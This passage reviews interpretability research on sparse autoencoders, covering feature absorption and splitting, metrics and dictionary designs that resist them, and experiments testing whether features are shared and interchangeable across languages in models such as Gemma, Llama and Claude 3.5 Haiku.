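The simplest remedy is to repeat the overlap measurement over several widths and seeds and report the range. Public dictionaries make it easy to vary the width but not the seed. Li had to train new SAEs because no public release offered a second seed, and Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope used the same seed. Repetition also won't reveal an error that all the dictionaries share. If every wide dictionary splits the plural by language because sparsity favours it, ten seeds will give the same misleading overlap.

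Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed almost as well as a normal dictionary. This method could bias comparisons between languages because rare features are less stable. Dropping them might remove language-specific features first and make the languages look more alike.

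Another option is to treat features with similar decoder directions as one unit, but the result depends on when they are grouped. In the Spanish and Russian example, merging P₁, P₂ and P₃ after choosing the top four features for each language leaves {P, a} and {P, d}, with an overlap of 1/3. Summing the effects within each group before choosing the top four restores the original overlap of 1/7. Grouping also repairs the split by language family if both parts kept the direction of P.

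It fails if the parts are combinations. Suppose that the directions for Spanish, Russian and plural are perpendicular and that the dictionary has learned "Spanish plural" and "Russian plural" as equal mixtures:

(v_Spanish + v_plural)/√2 and (v_Russian + v_plural)/√2

Two plural features can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 when the same plural component makes up half of each vector's squared length, so a grouping threshold of 0.7 keeps them apart. Lowering the threshold brings in unrelated features. Even at 0.7, linked features can be up to about 46 degrees apart, so two features linked through a third can be perpendicular. Larger groups also overlap more by chance, so the shuffled-label baseline has to use the same grouping.

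Comparing subspaces avoids the threshold. Take the decoder directions on each language's list, and let U_A and U_B be matrices whose r columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space as those directions. One measure of similarity is

s = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / r

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if the two spaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose the Spanish list contains the features "Spanish" and "Spanish plural", and the Russian list "Russian" and "Russian plural". They have no feature in common, and grouping at 0.7 does not help. But the first pair spans the plane of Spanish and plural, and the second the plane of Russian and plural. The planes share one of their two dimensions, so s = 0.5.

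Some evidence suggests that subspaces are more reproducible than features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one seed span nearly the same space as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. In an artificial test, they placed 20 known directions in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane but divided it differently each time. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

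A subspace does not specify which inputs activate it, so the measure cannot show whether the Spanish features respond to the same nouns as the Russian ones. Unless the features are weighted, the measure also counts one with a tiny effect as much as the strongest. Using subspaces also loses the countable units that made features attractive.

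## Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting, where researchers can find the parts of the split feature and add them back together. In absorption, a general feature, such as one for plural nouns, fires on most of the tokens it should but not on a few particular words. On those words a more specific feature fires instead, and its decoder direction contains the missing plural component. Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect, describe the specific feature as absorbing the general one.

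The k-sparse probes that detect splits would usually miss absorption. If a "plural" feature splits into one for nouns and one for verbs, adding the second feature catches many more plural tokens and raises the probe's F1 score sharply. But if a feature for "people" absorbs the plural on that word, and the word makes up 1% of plural tokens, adding the feature raises F1 by roughly 0.01 or less, which is below the 0.03 required to count as a split. The general plural feature's strongest examples don't reveal absorption either, because they don't include the words on which the feature fails.

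### Why the sparsity penalty rewards a hole

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data built from known concept directions. They represented four concepts by perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space and made each data point by adding the vectors of the concepts present in it. The first concept was present in 25% of the data points and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty recovered all four directions.

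They then changed the setup so that the second concept could occur only together with the first, just as "people" normally occurs only with the plural. The first feature kept the right decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the second concept was present. The second feature's decoder direction became the sum of both concepts' directions. The other two features stayed correct.

A short calculation explains why. Let p be the direction of the general concept and c that of the specific one, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The proof by Chanin and colleagues gives the two features these weights:

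| Feature | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | p − δc | p |
| Specific | c | c + δp |

If a vector contains only p, the general feature has an activation of 1 and the specific one is silent, so the reconstruction is p. If the vector is p + c, the general feature has an activation of 1 − δ and the specific one has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is then

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

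This is exact for every δ, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to avoid absorption. The L1 penalty, however, depends on δ. In the toy model, 20% of vectors contain p alone and 5% contain both concepts, so the average total activation of the two features is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ

It falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the general feature does not activate on any vector that contains c.

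The proof lets the specific feature's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which most SAEs forbid. If its length stays at 1, the specific feature needs an activation of √(1 + δ²), and absorption lowers the total on p + c from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this version and extends the argument to TopK SAEs, where full absorption uses one of the k places instead of two, leaving room for another feature. Partial absorption would free no places, since both features would still be active. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token.

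Absorption is often incomplete when concepts vary in strength. In another toy experiment, the general feature had an activation of 1 when its concept occurred alone, 0.22 when both concepts were present at strength 1, and 0 when the general concept's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also occur when the specific concept usually, but not always, implies the general one. When 5% of the specific concept's occurrences were without the general concept, the general feature still dropped to 0.67 on vectors with both. Grammar has many such near-implications. For example, "data" is plural for some writers and singular for others.

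*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which one general feature replaces several specific ones. In its model, a token expresses k specific concepts, each made up of a shared direction and a part of its own with length α. Using one feature per concept gives a loss of λk, where λ is the penalty for each active feature. Using only the shared direction gives a loss of λ plus an error of α²k, which is lower in total when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With k = 2 and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. With k = 1, using only the shared direction always gives the higher loss. A plural noun usually belongs to one language, so k is usually 1, and the model would predict separate features for "French plural" and "Turkish plural" if the dictionary is large enough to hold both.

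### The word "short"

The best-documented real case comes from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with "s", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", although a linear probe can detect the first letter in the activation vector and the model can spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, activates instead.

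The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream as feature 6510 does on other words.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues gave it a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". They compared the model's score for "S" with its average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. When they removed the component along the probe's direction from feature 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model therefore relied on the small "starts with S" component rather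 than on anything else the feature represents about the word.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues follow four steps for each letter:

1. Find the main features for the letter with a k-sparse probe.
2. Collect the tokens on which all these features are silent but a linear probe on the activation vector correctly detects the letter.
3. Estimate every feature's ablation effect on those tokens with integrated gradients.
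4. Count a token as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly. The thresholds were chosen by inspecting cases, and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would reportedly work about as well. The cosine threshold mainly saves ablations by filtering out features that clearly do not point along the probe's direction. About one in nine random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would still pass it, so the metric also requires a minimum lead.

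The metric probably underestimates absorption. It misses tokens on which two or more features absorb the letter together or the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating features at the original word has almost no effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0 (fewer active features per token). Results from two later studies, which both trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fit the L0 trend. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 with 40 active features per token, while Jin and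 colleagues measured 0.19 with 100. The two studies used different training text, so L0 may not explain the whole difference.

Raising L0 does not fully solve the problem, because letter features in high-L0 dictionaries tend to fire on words that start with other letters. No Gemma Scope dictionary had letter features as accurate as the linear probe.

Narrower dictionaries are more prone to hedging, the merging of concepts that tend to occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-feature SAE on data containing a general concept and a specific concept that implied it. The feature learned the general concept's direction plus about a quarter as much of the specific concept's. Reconstruction error causes hedging, and a stronger L1 penalty did not prevent it in this case. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer,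 but it persisted even at 65,536. Researchers therefore cannot avoid both absorption and hedging by choosing the right width.

### How absorption could distort overlap

Chanin and colleagues tested only English words, so the effect on comparisons between languages has to be inferred from the mechanism. A general feature has a hole where a more specific feature fires in its place, and an SAE learns more of these specific features for text that is common in its training data. An SAE trained mostly on English could easily have separate features for "people" and "children". It is less likely to have one for "insanlar", the Turkish word for people, especially if the tokenizer splits the word into "insan" and "lar". The shared plural feature would then have more holes in English than in Turkish, even if the model represents the plural identically in both.

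Ranking features by their effect on a probe can still find the absorbers, because a strongly active feature like 1085 can score as high as the general one despite its weak alignment. But the ranking would list the "people" feature only for English, so a researcher might conclude that English has its own way of representing the plural.

Suppose two languages would have identical lists of 32 features without absorption. In one language, ten word features absorb part of "plural" and displace ten other features from the list. The lists now share 22 of 42 distinct features, so the Jaccard index falls from 1 to 0.52 even though neither the model nor the grammar of either language has changed.

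Absorption can also leave the Jaccard index unchanged. Suppose the shared plural feature accounts for 70% of the total effect on the probe in both languages, and 31 other shared features account for the rest. In English, 100 word features then absorb 40% of the plural feature's effect. Each absorber has only 0.28% of the total, too little to enter the top 32, so the lists remain identical and the index stays at 1, even though the plural feature's share in English has fallen to 42%. A weighted overlap over the whole dictionary would show the change by falling to 0.72/1.28, or 0.56, but it would still count the absorbed part as a difference between the languages.

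Setting the shared feature to zero would also not remove the plural completely, because another feature carries it in "people". Chanin and colleagues saw something similar when they used letter features to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B gave for a word. The answer switched completely for some words and did not change at all for others, and the edits worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 features than with 65,000.

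### Telling absorption from separate coding

If a plural feature fires on Spanish nouns but not on some Turkish ones, there are at least three possible explanations. Another feature may have absorbed the plural, the plural signal may be too weak to pass the feature's threshold, or the model may use a separate direction for the Turkish plural. They predict different results on the tokens where the shared feature is silent:

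| Check | Absorption | Weak signal | Separate direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the activation vector along the shared plural direction | Normal | Low | Near zero |
| Another active feature contributes that direction | Yes | No | No |
| Where the misses occur | On particular words | On scattered tokens | On nearly all Turkish plurals |
| Result in a dictionary less prone to absorption | The feature fires | Many misses remain | The misses remain |

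If the directions for two languages are only partly separate, the result can look like a weak signal. For example, if the Spanish and Turkish plural directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a Turkish plural will have 60% of its normal strength along the Spanish direction. Training a second probe on Turkish would help tell the two cases apart, because it should find the plural at full strength if the direction is separate.

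For the second check, researchers can use a variant of the absorption metric that requires no ablation. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the activation vector's projection onto the probe's direction d comes from feature j:

share of feature j = f_j(x)(v_j·d) / (x·d)

A feature with an activation of 10 and an alignment of 0.12 contributes 1.2 to the projection, or 60% if the whole vector's projection is 2. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts a case as full absorption when the main features are inactive and the largest contributor supplies at least 40% of the projection. It applies this test in GPT-2 to families of concepts as well as to first letters.

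This variant works at any layer and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model name the concept, so researchers could apply it to treebank sentences in many languages. For Turkish, they could take d from a plural probe trained on Spanish to check whether the supposed absorber carries the same direction. They would still need an ablation like the one for "short" to show that the model uses it.

The benchmark results for absorption cover only the first letters of English words, so they do not show how often absorption happens to grammatical features or whether it differs between languages. The Serbian misses that Karne counted may be cases of absorption, but a miss rate shows only that a feature did not activate, not whether another feature carried its direction. A feature for Serbian text in general is an unlikely absorber, because text can be in Serbian without being about, for example, government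 policy. The absorber would have to be specific to a Serbian word or phrase, and a dictionary of 16,384 features probably has few of those. A weak signal is at least as plausible an explanation for the misses.

### Dictionaries designed to resist absorption

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are the best-known remedy. Bussmann and colleagues divide a dictionary of 65,536 features into five nested parts, of which the smallest contains the first 2,048 features and the largest contains them all. Each part has to reconstruct the activation vector by itself, and the training loss adds up the five errors:

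loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest part. If "plural" is in that part and "people" is not, a hole in the plural feature is costly, because no other feature in the smallest part can fill it. In the toy model with p and c, full absorption would double the squared error of the smallest part on vectors with both concepts, from 1 to 2.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It also needed only one feature per letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train.

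Bussmann and colleagues also show the difference between ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 features, one feature fires on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature does not fire on "Lily", which has its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features has both a "Lily" feature and a feature for female names that still fires on "Lily".

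This protection is weaker for rare concepts. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct mostly English text, so they may well include a general plural feature but probably not one for the Turkish dative. If the dative feature and its potential absorbers all belong to the outermost part, the nested loss does not discourage absorption among them.

The small inner parts of Matryoshka SAEs are prone to hedging, so these SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two problems by giving the inner parts less weight in the loss. When they weighted each part at about 0.75 times the next larger one, the SAE scored better on several tests than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE, and its absorption rate remained low. They do not expect one weighting to suit every feature.

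Other designs add a penalty to an ordinary SAE. OrtSAE discourages features from having similar decoder directions. The penalty introduced by Jin and colleagues also makes it expensive to spread one concept over two features with similar directions. They compared the designs in SAEs with 65,536 features and 100 active per token, using five random seeds each:

| SAE | Absorption rate | Output fidelity |
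|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

Output fidelity measures how closely the model's predictions match its original ones when it runs on the reconstruction, with 1 as a perfect match. Matryoshka has a lower absorption rate than C2R in this comparison, although Jin and colleagues describe C2R as consistently best on absorption. C2R's fidelity is 0.003 higher, so it is the better choice only if that difference matters to the researcher.

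C2R could also inflate the measured overlap between languages. If a model has separate but similar directions for the Spanish and Russian plural, the penalty encourages the SAE to merge them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the general risk of suppressing distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the co-occurrence patterns in the training text that encourage absorption. This consistently reduced absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

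Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the firing rule. The SAE assigns specific features to general "parent" features during training, and a specific feature can fire only if its parent does:

f*_child(x) = f_child(x) if f*_parent(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

If "people" were a child of "plural", it could fire only when "plural" fired, so full absorption would be impossible for that pair. On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features, Tree SAEs had absorption rates similar to those of Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the vectors better. But they also had more features that never fired, because a child with an unsuitable parent gets little training.

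The firing rule also allows the parent to fire weakly. Cao and colleagues describe a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" that was weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A feature for those political words therefore appeared to be its child, although their meanings are unrelated. Similarly, a plural feature could fire just enough to let a "people" feature fire, while the "people" feature carried most of the plural direction. Tree SAEs discourage this by also training each level of the tree to reduce the reconstruction error.

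### Testing whether a feature fires when it should

Researchers who use an existing dictionary can at least check whether its features fail to fire on texts where they should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect 15 texts on which a feature fires and ask a language model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. This method needs no feature label, so a bad label cannot distort the result.

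This depends on the generated texts being similar enough to the feature's real examples. In a blind test, human raters could not tell generated texts from real examples in 79% of cases where the text had failed to activate the feature, and in 83% of cases where it had activated it. These rates are close, so most failures were probably due to the feature and not to the generated text.

In Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Some features were easy to interpret but had low sensitivity. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in one of the largest dictionaries, 82 fired on half of their new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, so a dictionary with low scores on the first-letter test can still have features that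 fail to fire where they should.

A low score could result from absorption, a high threshold or a concept narrower than the examples suggest, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The method would extend easily to other languages. Researchers could generate the new texts in both English and Turkish and compare the two scores to see whether a feature is unreliable in general or weak specifically in Turkish. They could then look for absorbers in the Turkish texts that the feature missed.

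Rare features would be hard to test this way. Tian and colleagues exclude any feature with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and any that often fails to fire on shortened versions of its own examples. The two filters together removed 51% of the features sampled from the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% of those sampled from the million-feature dictionaries. In a mostly English sample, the first filter would remove many of the features that respond only to Turkish or Serbian.

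## Whether shared features do the same work in every language

A feature that fires on plural nouns in both Spanish and Turkish could still affect the model's output in only one of them. Calling a feature "shared" can mean three things. Recurrence means the feature appears in several languages, either among the active features or on a ranked list. Effect means changing the feature changes the model's output in the same way in each language. Interchangeability means the feature's activation in one language can replace its activation in another without disturbing the output.

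Suppose a plural feature usually has an activation of 4 in Spanish and 1 in Turkish, and in each language the model writes a plural verb only if the activation exceeds half its usual value. Setting the feature to zero makes the verb singular in both languages, so the feature has the same effect in both. But copying the Turkish value of 1 into a Spanish sentence also makes the verb singular, so the values are not interchangeable. If no later layer uses a feature, swapping its values between languages never changes the output, so swaps are informative only for features that have an effect.

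### Steering translations with one feature

Brinkmann and colleagues tested for an effect by steering translations between English, French, German and Turkish. For each of tense, gender and number (only tense and number in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender), they hand-picked the multilingual feature whose activations were easiest to interpret. While the model translated, they fixed this feature, only at the last token of each step, at a multiple of its highest activation in 20 million tokens of web text. They chose the multiple that worked best.

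They used 64 examples per setting and scored the results with their linear probes. Efficacy was the share of examples in which the probe's label changed, for instance from present to past. They ran the probes on the finished translations in a new run without the intervention, so the probes measured a change in the text rather than the intervention. Selectivity was the share of examples in which the probes' labels for all other concepts stayed the same.

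Intervening on one feature was often enough to change the translation, though for some concepts it often failed. Side effects on other concepts were rare. But the selectivity score needs to be read together with efficacy, because an intervention that never changes the translation has perfect selectivity. Counting side effects only in examples where the intervention succeeded would be a stricter measure.

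On more natural sentences, some interventions failed and others produced degenerate text, such as one token repeated endlessly. Brinkmann and colleagues also had to tune the activation separately for each concept and language, often to values far above any that occur naturally. Simpler methods steer better than SAEs on AxBench, so some of these failures may come from the SAE dictionary rather than a lack of shared features across languages.

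Even the successes support a narrower claim than "the model uses this feature in every language". If c is the chosen activation, the intervention replaces x with

x′ = x + (c − f_i(x)) v_i

The experiment sets the feature to c whether or not it would have fired, so it shows only that later layers respond similarly to the direction v_i when the model writes French or German. To test whether the model normally relies on the feature in Turkish, researchers would have to remove it while the model writes ordinary Turkish. The separate tuning for each language is also weak evidence that the feature is not interchangeable across languages, since one value did not work equally well in all of them.

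### English tense features in German

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) took features found in English and tried them in German. They trained TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia text in seven languages, none of them German. To find tense features, they combined two rankings: how closely a feature's direction matched words such as "did" and "will", and how useful it was to a probe for tense. They then searched for the features and scaling factors that worked best on 30 practice questions per tense.

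In the multiple-choice test, the model had to complete prompts such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" with "barks", "barked" or "will bark". Tumurchuluun and colleagues multiplied the features for the correct tense by 2 or 5, or reduced them to a tenth, at layer 15, layer 16 or both. The table gives the best result from amplifying the features, and the result of reducing them at the same layer or layers.

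| Correct tense | Original model | Best amplified | Reduced to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| English past | 81% | 84% | 80% |
| English present | 39% | 50% | 37% |
| English future | 76% | 85% | 74% |
| German past | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| German present | 60% | 71% | 72% |
| German future | 44% | 45% | 45% |

In English, amplifying the features helped and reducing them hurt slightly, as one would expect of tense features. Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that these features transfer to the German past and present but not to the future. The result for the present is doubtful because reducing the features raised accuracy as much as amplifying them did, so a stronger "present" signal cannot alone explain the gain. The result for the past looks more like real transfer, but the gain is only 5 points in the best of six settings, and the sampling error with 500 questions is about 2 points.

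The future tense fails to transfer, and one proposed explanation is German word order, which puts "wird" early in the clause and the main verb at the end ("Sie wird eine Länge von Metern haben"). Tokenization and word frequency have not been ruled out as causes.

### Twenty-two recurring features and one strong effect

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that recurrence can mislead. Wu and colleagues had earlier found features in Gemma 2 that lead the model to start translating, but only with English instructions and English source texts. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the search in four settings, two of which had no English source or target text. They used small instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 features per layer.

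They looked for features at three places in the prompt, such as the last token of the target language's name. A candidate had to be active in more than 60% of the examples, have a mean activation above 10, and be among the 50 strongest. Removing it also had to shift the model's vector in a consistent direction, with a single direction accounting for at least 95% of the variation in the shifts. In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings, though the matching number is a coincidence.

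Nguyen and colleagues then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, at the last token of the prompt and had the model translate 862 new texts. They scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when zeroed. Feature 5717 in layer 10 stood out in Gemma 2, and feature 2456 in layer 20 stood out in Gemma 3.

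| Translation and language of the instruction | Gemma 2, doubled | Gemma 2, removed | Gemma 3, doubled | Gemma 3, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, English | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.40 | −3.29 |
| Chinese to English, Chinese | +2.33 | −0.49 | +1.45 | −3.49 |
| Chinese to Japanese, Chinese | +5.22 | −3.96 | +2.23 | −3.78 |
| Chinese to Japanese, English | +3.66 | −4.79 | +0.59 | −4.15 |

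These two features also worked outside the settings used to find them. Nguyen and colleagues tested 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, adding Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature improved the score in all 23, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and removing it lowered the score in all 23. In Gemma 3, doubling it gave a statistically significant improvement in 19, and removing it lowered the score in 22. In the remaining combination, Arabic to English with an Arabic instruction, neither change had a significant effect.

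The features seem to affect whether the model translates at all more than how well it translates. When Gemma 2 was asked to translate from English to Chinese, 36% of its outputs were not in Chinese. This fell to 22% when the feature was doubled and rose to 53% when it was removed. In one example, removing the feature led the model to write an English summary of a news report about strikes. Doubling the feature made little difference to summarisation or to finding names in text, but Gemma 2 already did so badly on most of those tests that its scores could hardly have shown a loss.

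Nguyen and colleagues describe the other 21 features in each model as having small or inconsistent effects. This description fits Gemma 2 better than Gemma 3, where six of the 21 also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when removed in all four settings, though usually by less than a point. Several features may therefore help start translation in Gemma 3. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that features could work jointly but did not test this.

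Removing another Gemma 3 feature, number 273 in layer 12, lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing feature 2456 did. Doubling feature 273 also lowered the score, so it failed the test for a translation switch. But the model depends on it in all four settings, so it has a shared effect of a different kind.

The candidate features had to be strong and consistent, but they did not have to affect translation. The check covers the direction of the shift but not its size, so a feature with a tiny but uniform influence passes. The low success rate is therefore a warning about relying on overlap among active features. It applies less to lists that rank features by their effect on the output, because most of the weak candidates would have placed low on them.

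The grammar lists of Brinkmann and colleagues rank features by their effect on a probe, not on the text, so they lie somewhere in between. Researchers could test each shared plural feature by doubling it, then removing it, and measuring the model's choice of verb in every language. Nobody knows whether one in 22 of the features would pass this test or most of them would.

### Moving groups of features between languages

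*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes experiments that took features from an English prompt and inserted them into Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while the model processed other languages. The researchers gave the model prompts in English, French and Chinese that called for the opposite of "small", and used cross-layer transcoders to graph which features led to the answer. Of the 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) were influential enough to remain in the simplified graphs for all three.

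The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- **Operation:** they suppressed the features for antonyms and inserted features for synonyms from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Word:** they replaced features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
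- **Language:** they replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first swap required inserting the synonym features at six times their normal activation. The change began to work at about four times normal activation in each of the three languages, so the extra strength was probably needed because the features capture only part of what the model uses, not because the swap crossed between languages. The experiment is good evidence that the languages share an operation, but it covers a handful of short prompts and swaps whole groups of features, so it cannot show that each feature in a group is interchangeable.

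The researchers describe English as the default output. The multilingual features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations, which depended more on language-specific features. The French answer uses both kinds of feature, so a list of only the shared ones would describe the English computation more completely than the French one.

They also measured overlap on whole paragraphs. For each paragraph and its French or Chinese translation, they recorded every feature that fired and computed the Jaccard index of the two sets, with unrelated paragraphs as the baseline. Overlap was low in the model's first and last layers and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

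Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that this overlap rises with the length of the text. To test whether longer texts simply collect more accidental activations, the team compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of their French translations. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, though they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. The team concludes that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads, but presents the result as preliminary. Either way, overlaps from texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

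### Swapping a feature's values

Anthropic's experiments replaced one concept with another. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested interchangeability more directly by keeping the features and exchanging only their values. Bogdanov and Huang gave five small models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only those that a model solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model.

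For each layer, they trained a TopK SAE with 128 active features per token. They took the activation vectors from two solutions to the same problem, such as a German one and a Chinese one, and found the set S of features active in both. They then gave these features their Chinese values in the German solution:

x′ = x_German + sum over i in S of (f_i(x_Chinese) − f_i(x_German)) v_i

The features outside S and the reconstruction error stayed the same. Finally, they measured how much the model's prediction changed at the end of its reasoning, just before the answer. Their main score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 for identical predictions) divided by the number of features swapped.

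They also trained a second SAE for each layer, with an extra loss term that favors similar activations for the same problem in any language. The last column of the table shows the number of layers in which this second SAE made swaps less disruptive per feature. The other columns show results for the ordinary SAEs, with ranges taken across the layers tested.

| Model | Active features shared | Swaps that changed the top prediction | Layers improved by the extra loss |
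|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% | 0 of 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% | 14 of 14 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 5–13% | 7 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% | 7 of 17 |

The extra loss made feature activations more similar across languages in almost every layer, but it made the features more interchangeable in only 39 of 78 layers. Similarity increased most in Llama, yet most of Llama's layers did not improve on the swap test. Training a dictionary to make activations more similar across languages therefore does not guarantee that its features have the same function in each language.

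Gemma had by far the most shared features, and swapping them changed its top prediction most often. The prediction changed more often partly because a swap in Gemma changes about 114 features at once, compared with about seven in Llama. The disruption per feature was similar in the two models. Dividing by the number of features is fair only if their effects are additive, which they may not be.

It is also unclear how much of the disruption comes from language. Bogdanov and Huang's same-language control swaps values between two identical runs, so it changes nothing. Swapping values between two different English solutions to the same problem would be a better control, since those would also differ in wording and order of steps. The procedure pairs tokens by counting back up to 500 tokens from the end of the reasoning, so a German step may well receive values from a different Chinese step.

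The features that Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Phi shared most consistently were not the most interesting for reasoning. Many fired on the full stop or colon next to the answer, and one in Llama fired on the verb that introduces the answer, such as "ist" in German or "es" in Spanish.

### Whether the gaps come from the models or the dictionaries

Bogdanov and Huang attribute the difference in feature sharing, 87–96% in Gemma and 4–6% in Llama, to the models. There are several reasons to suspect the dictionaries instead, including how little text they were trained on. The Llama dictionaries, with 12,288 features each, were trained on about 790,000 activation vectors over 17 layers, or 46,000 per layer. Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million tokens were far too few to produce stable features in another model.

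A mismatch between training and testing could matter even more. Bogdanov and Huang trained the SAEs on normalised activations, subtracting each coordinate's average and scaling its spread to 1. But they applied the encoders to the original activations when they swapped values and counted shared features. Suppose a coordinate averages 500 with a spread of 10. During training, the encoder mostly received values between −1 and 1, but in the swap test it receives values from 490 to 510. A feature with a weight of 0.5 on that coordinate gets a score of about 250 on every token, so it is always among the 128 most active, and any two texts would share it.

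This would explain an odd result in Gemma. At layer 21, substituting values from a different problem was no more disruptive than substituting values from the same problem (0.0081 against 0.0088 per feature), so the shared features seem to carry little information about the problem. Shuffling the values among the features was about seven times as disruptive, which would be expected if the same features had nearly the same large values on every text.

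Bogdanov and Huang repeated the swaps with normalised activations for a few layers. The comparison between the two SAEs gave the same result in both Qwen layers but reversed in three of the four Llama and Phi layers. The check produced no valid swaps for Gemma, so Gemma's figure of 87–96% remains untested. Bogdanov and Huang treat the Qwen result as robust and the results for individual Llama and Phi layers as dependent on the procedure.

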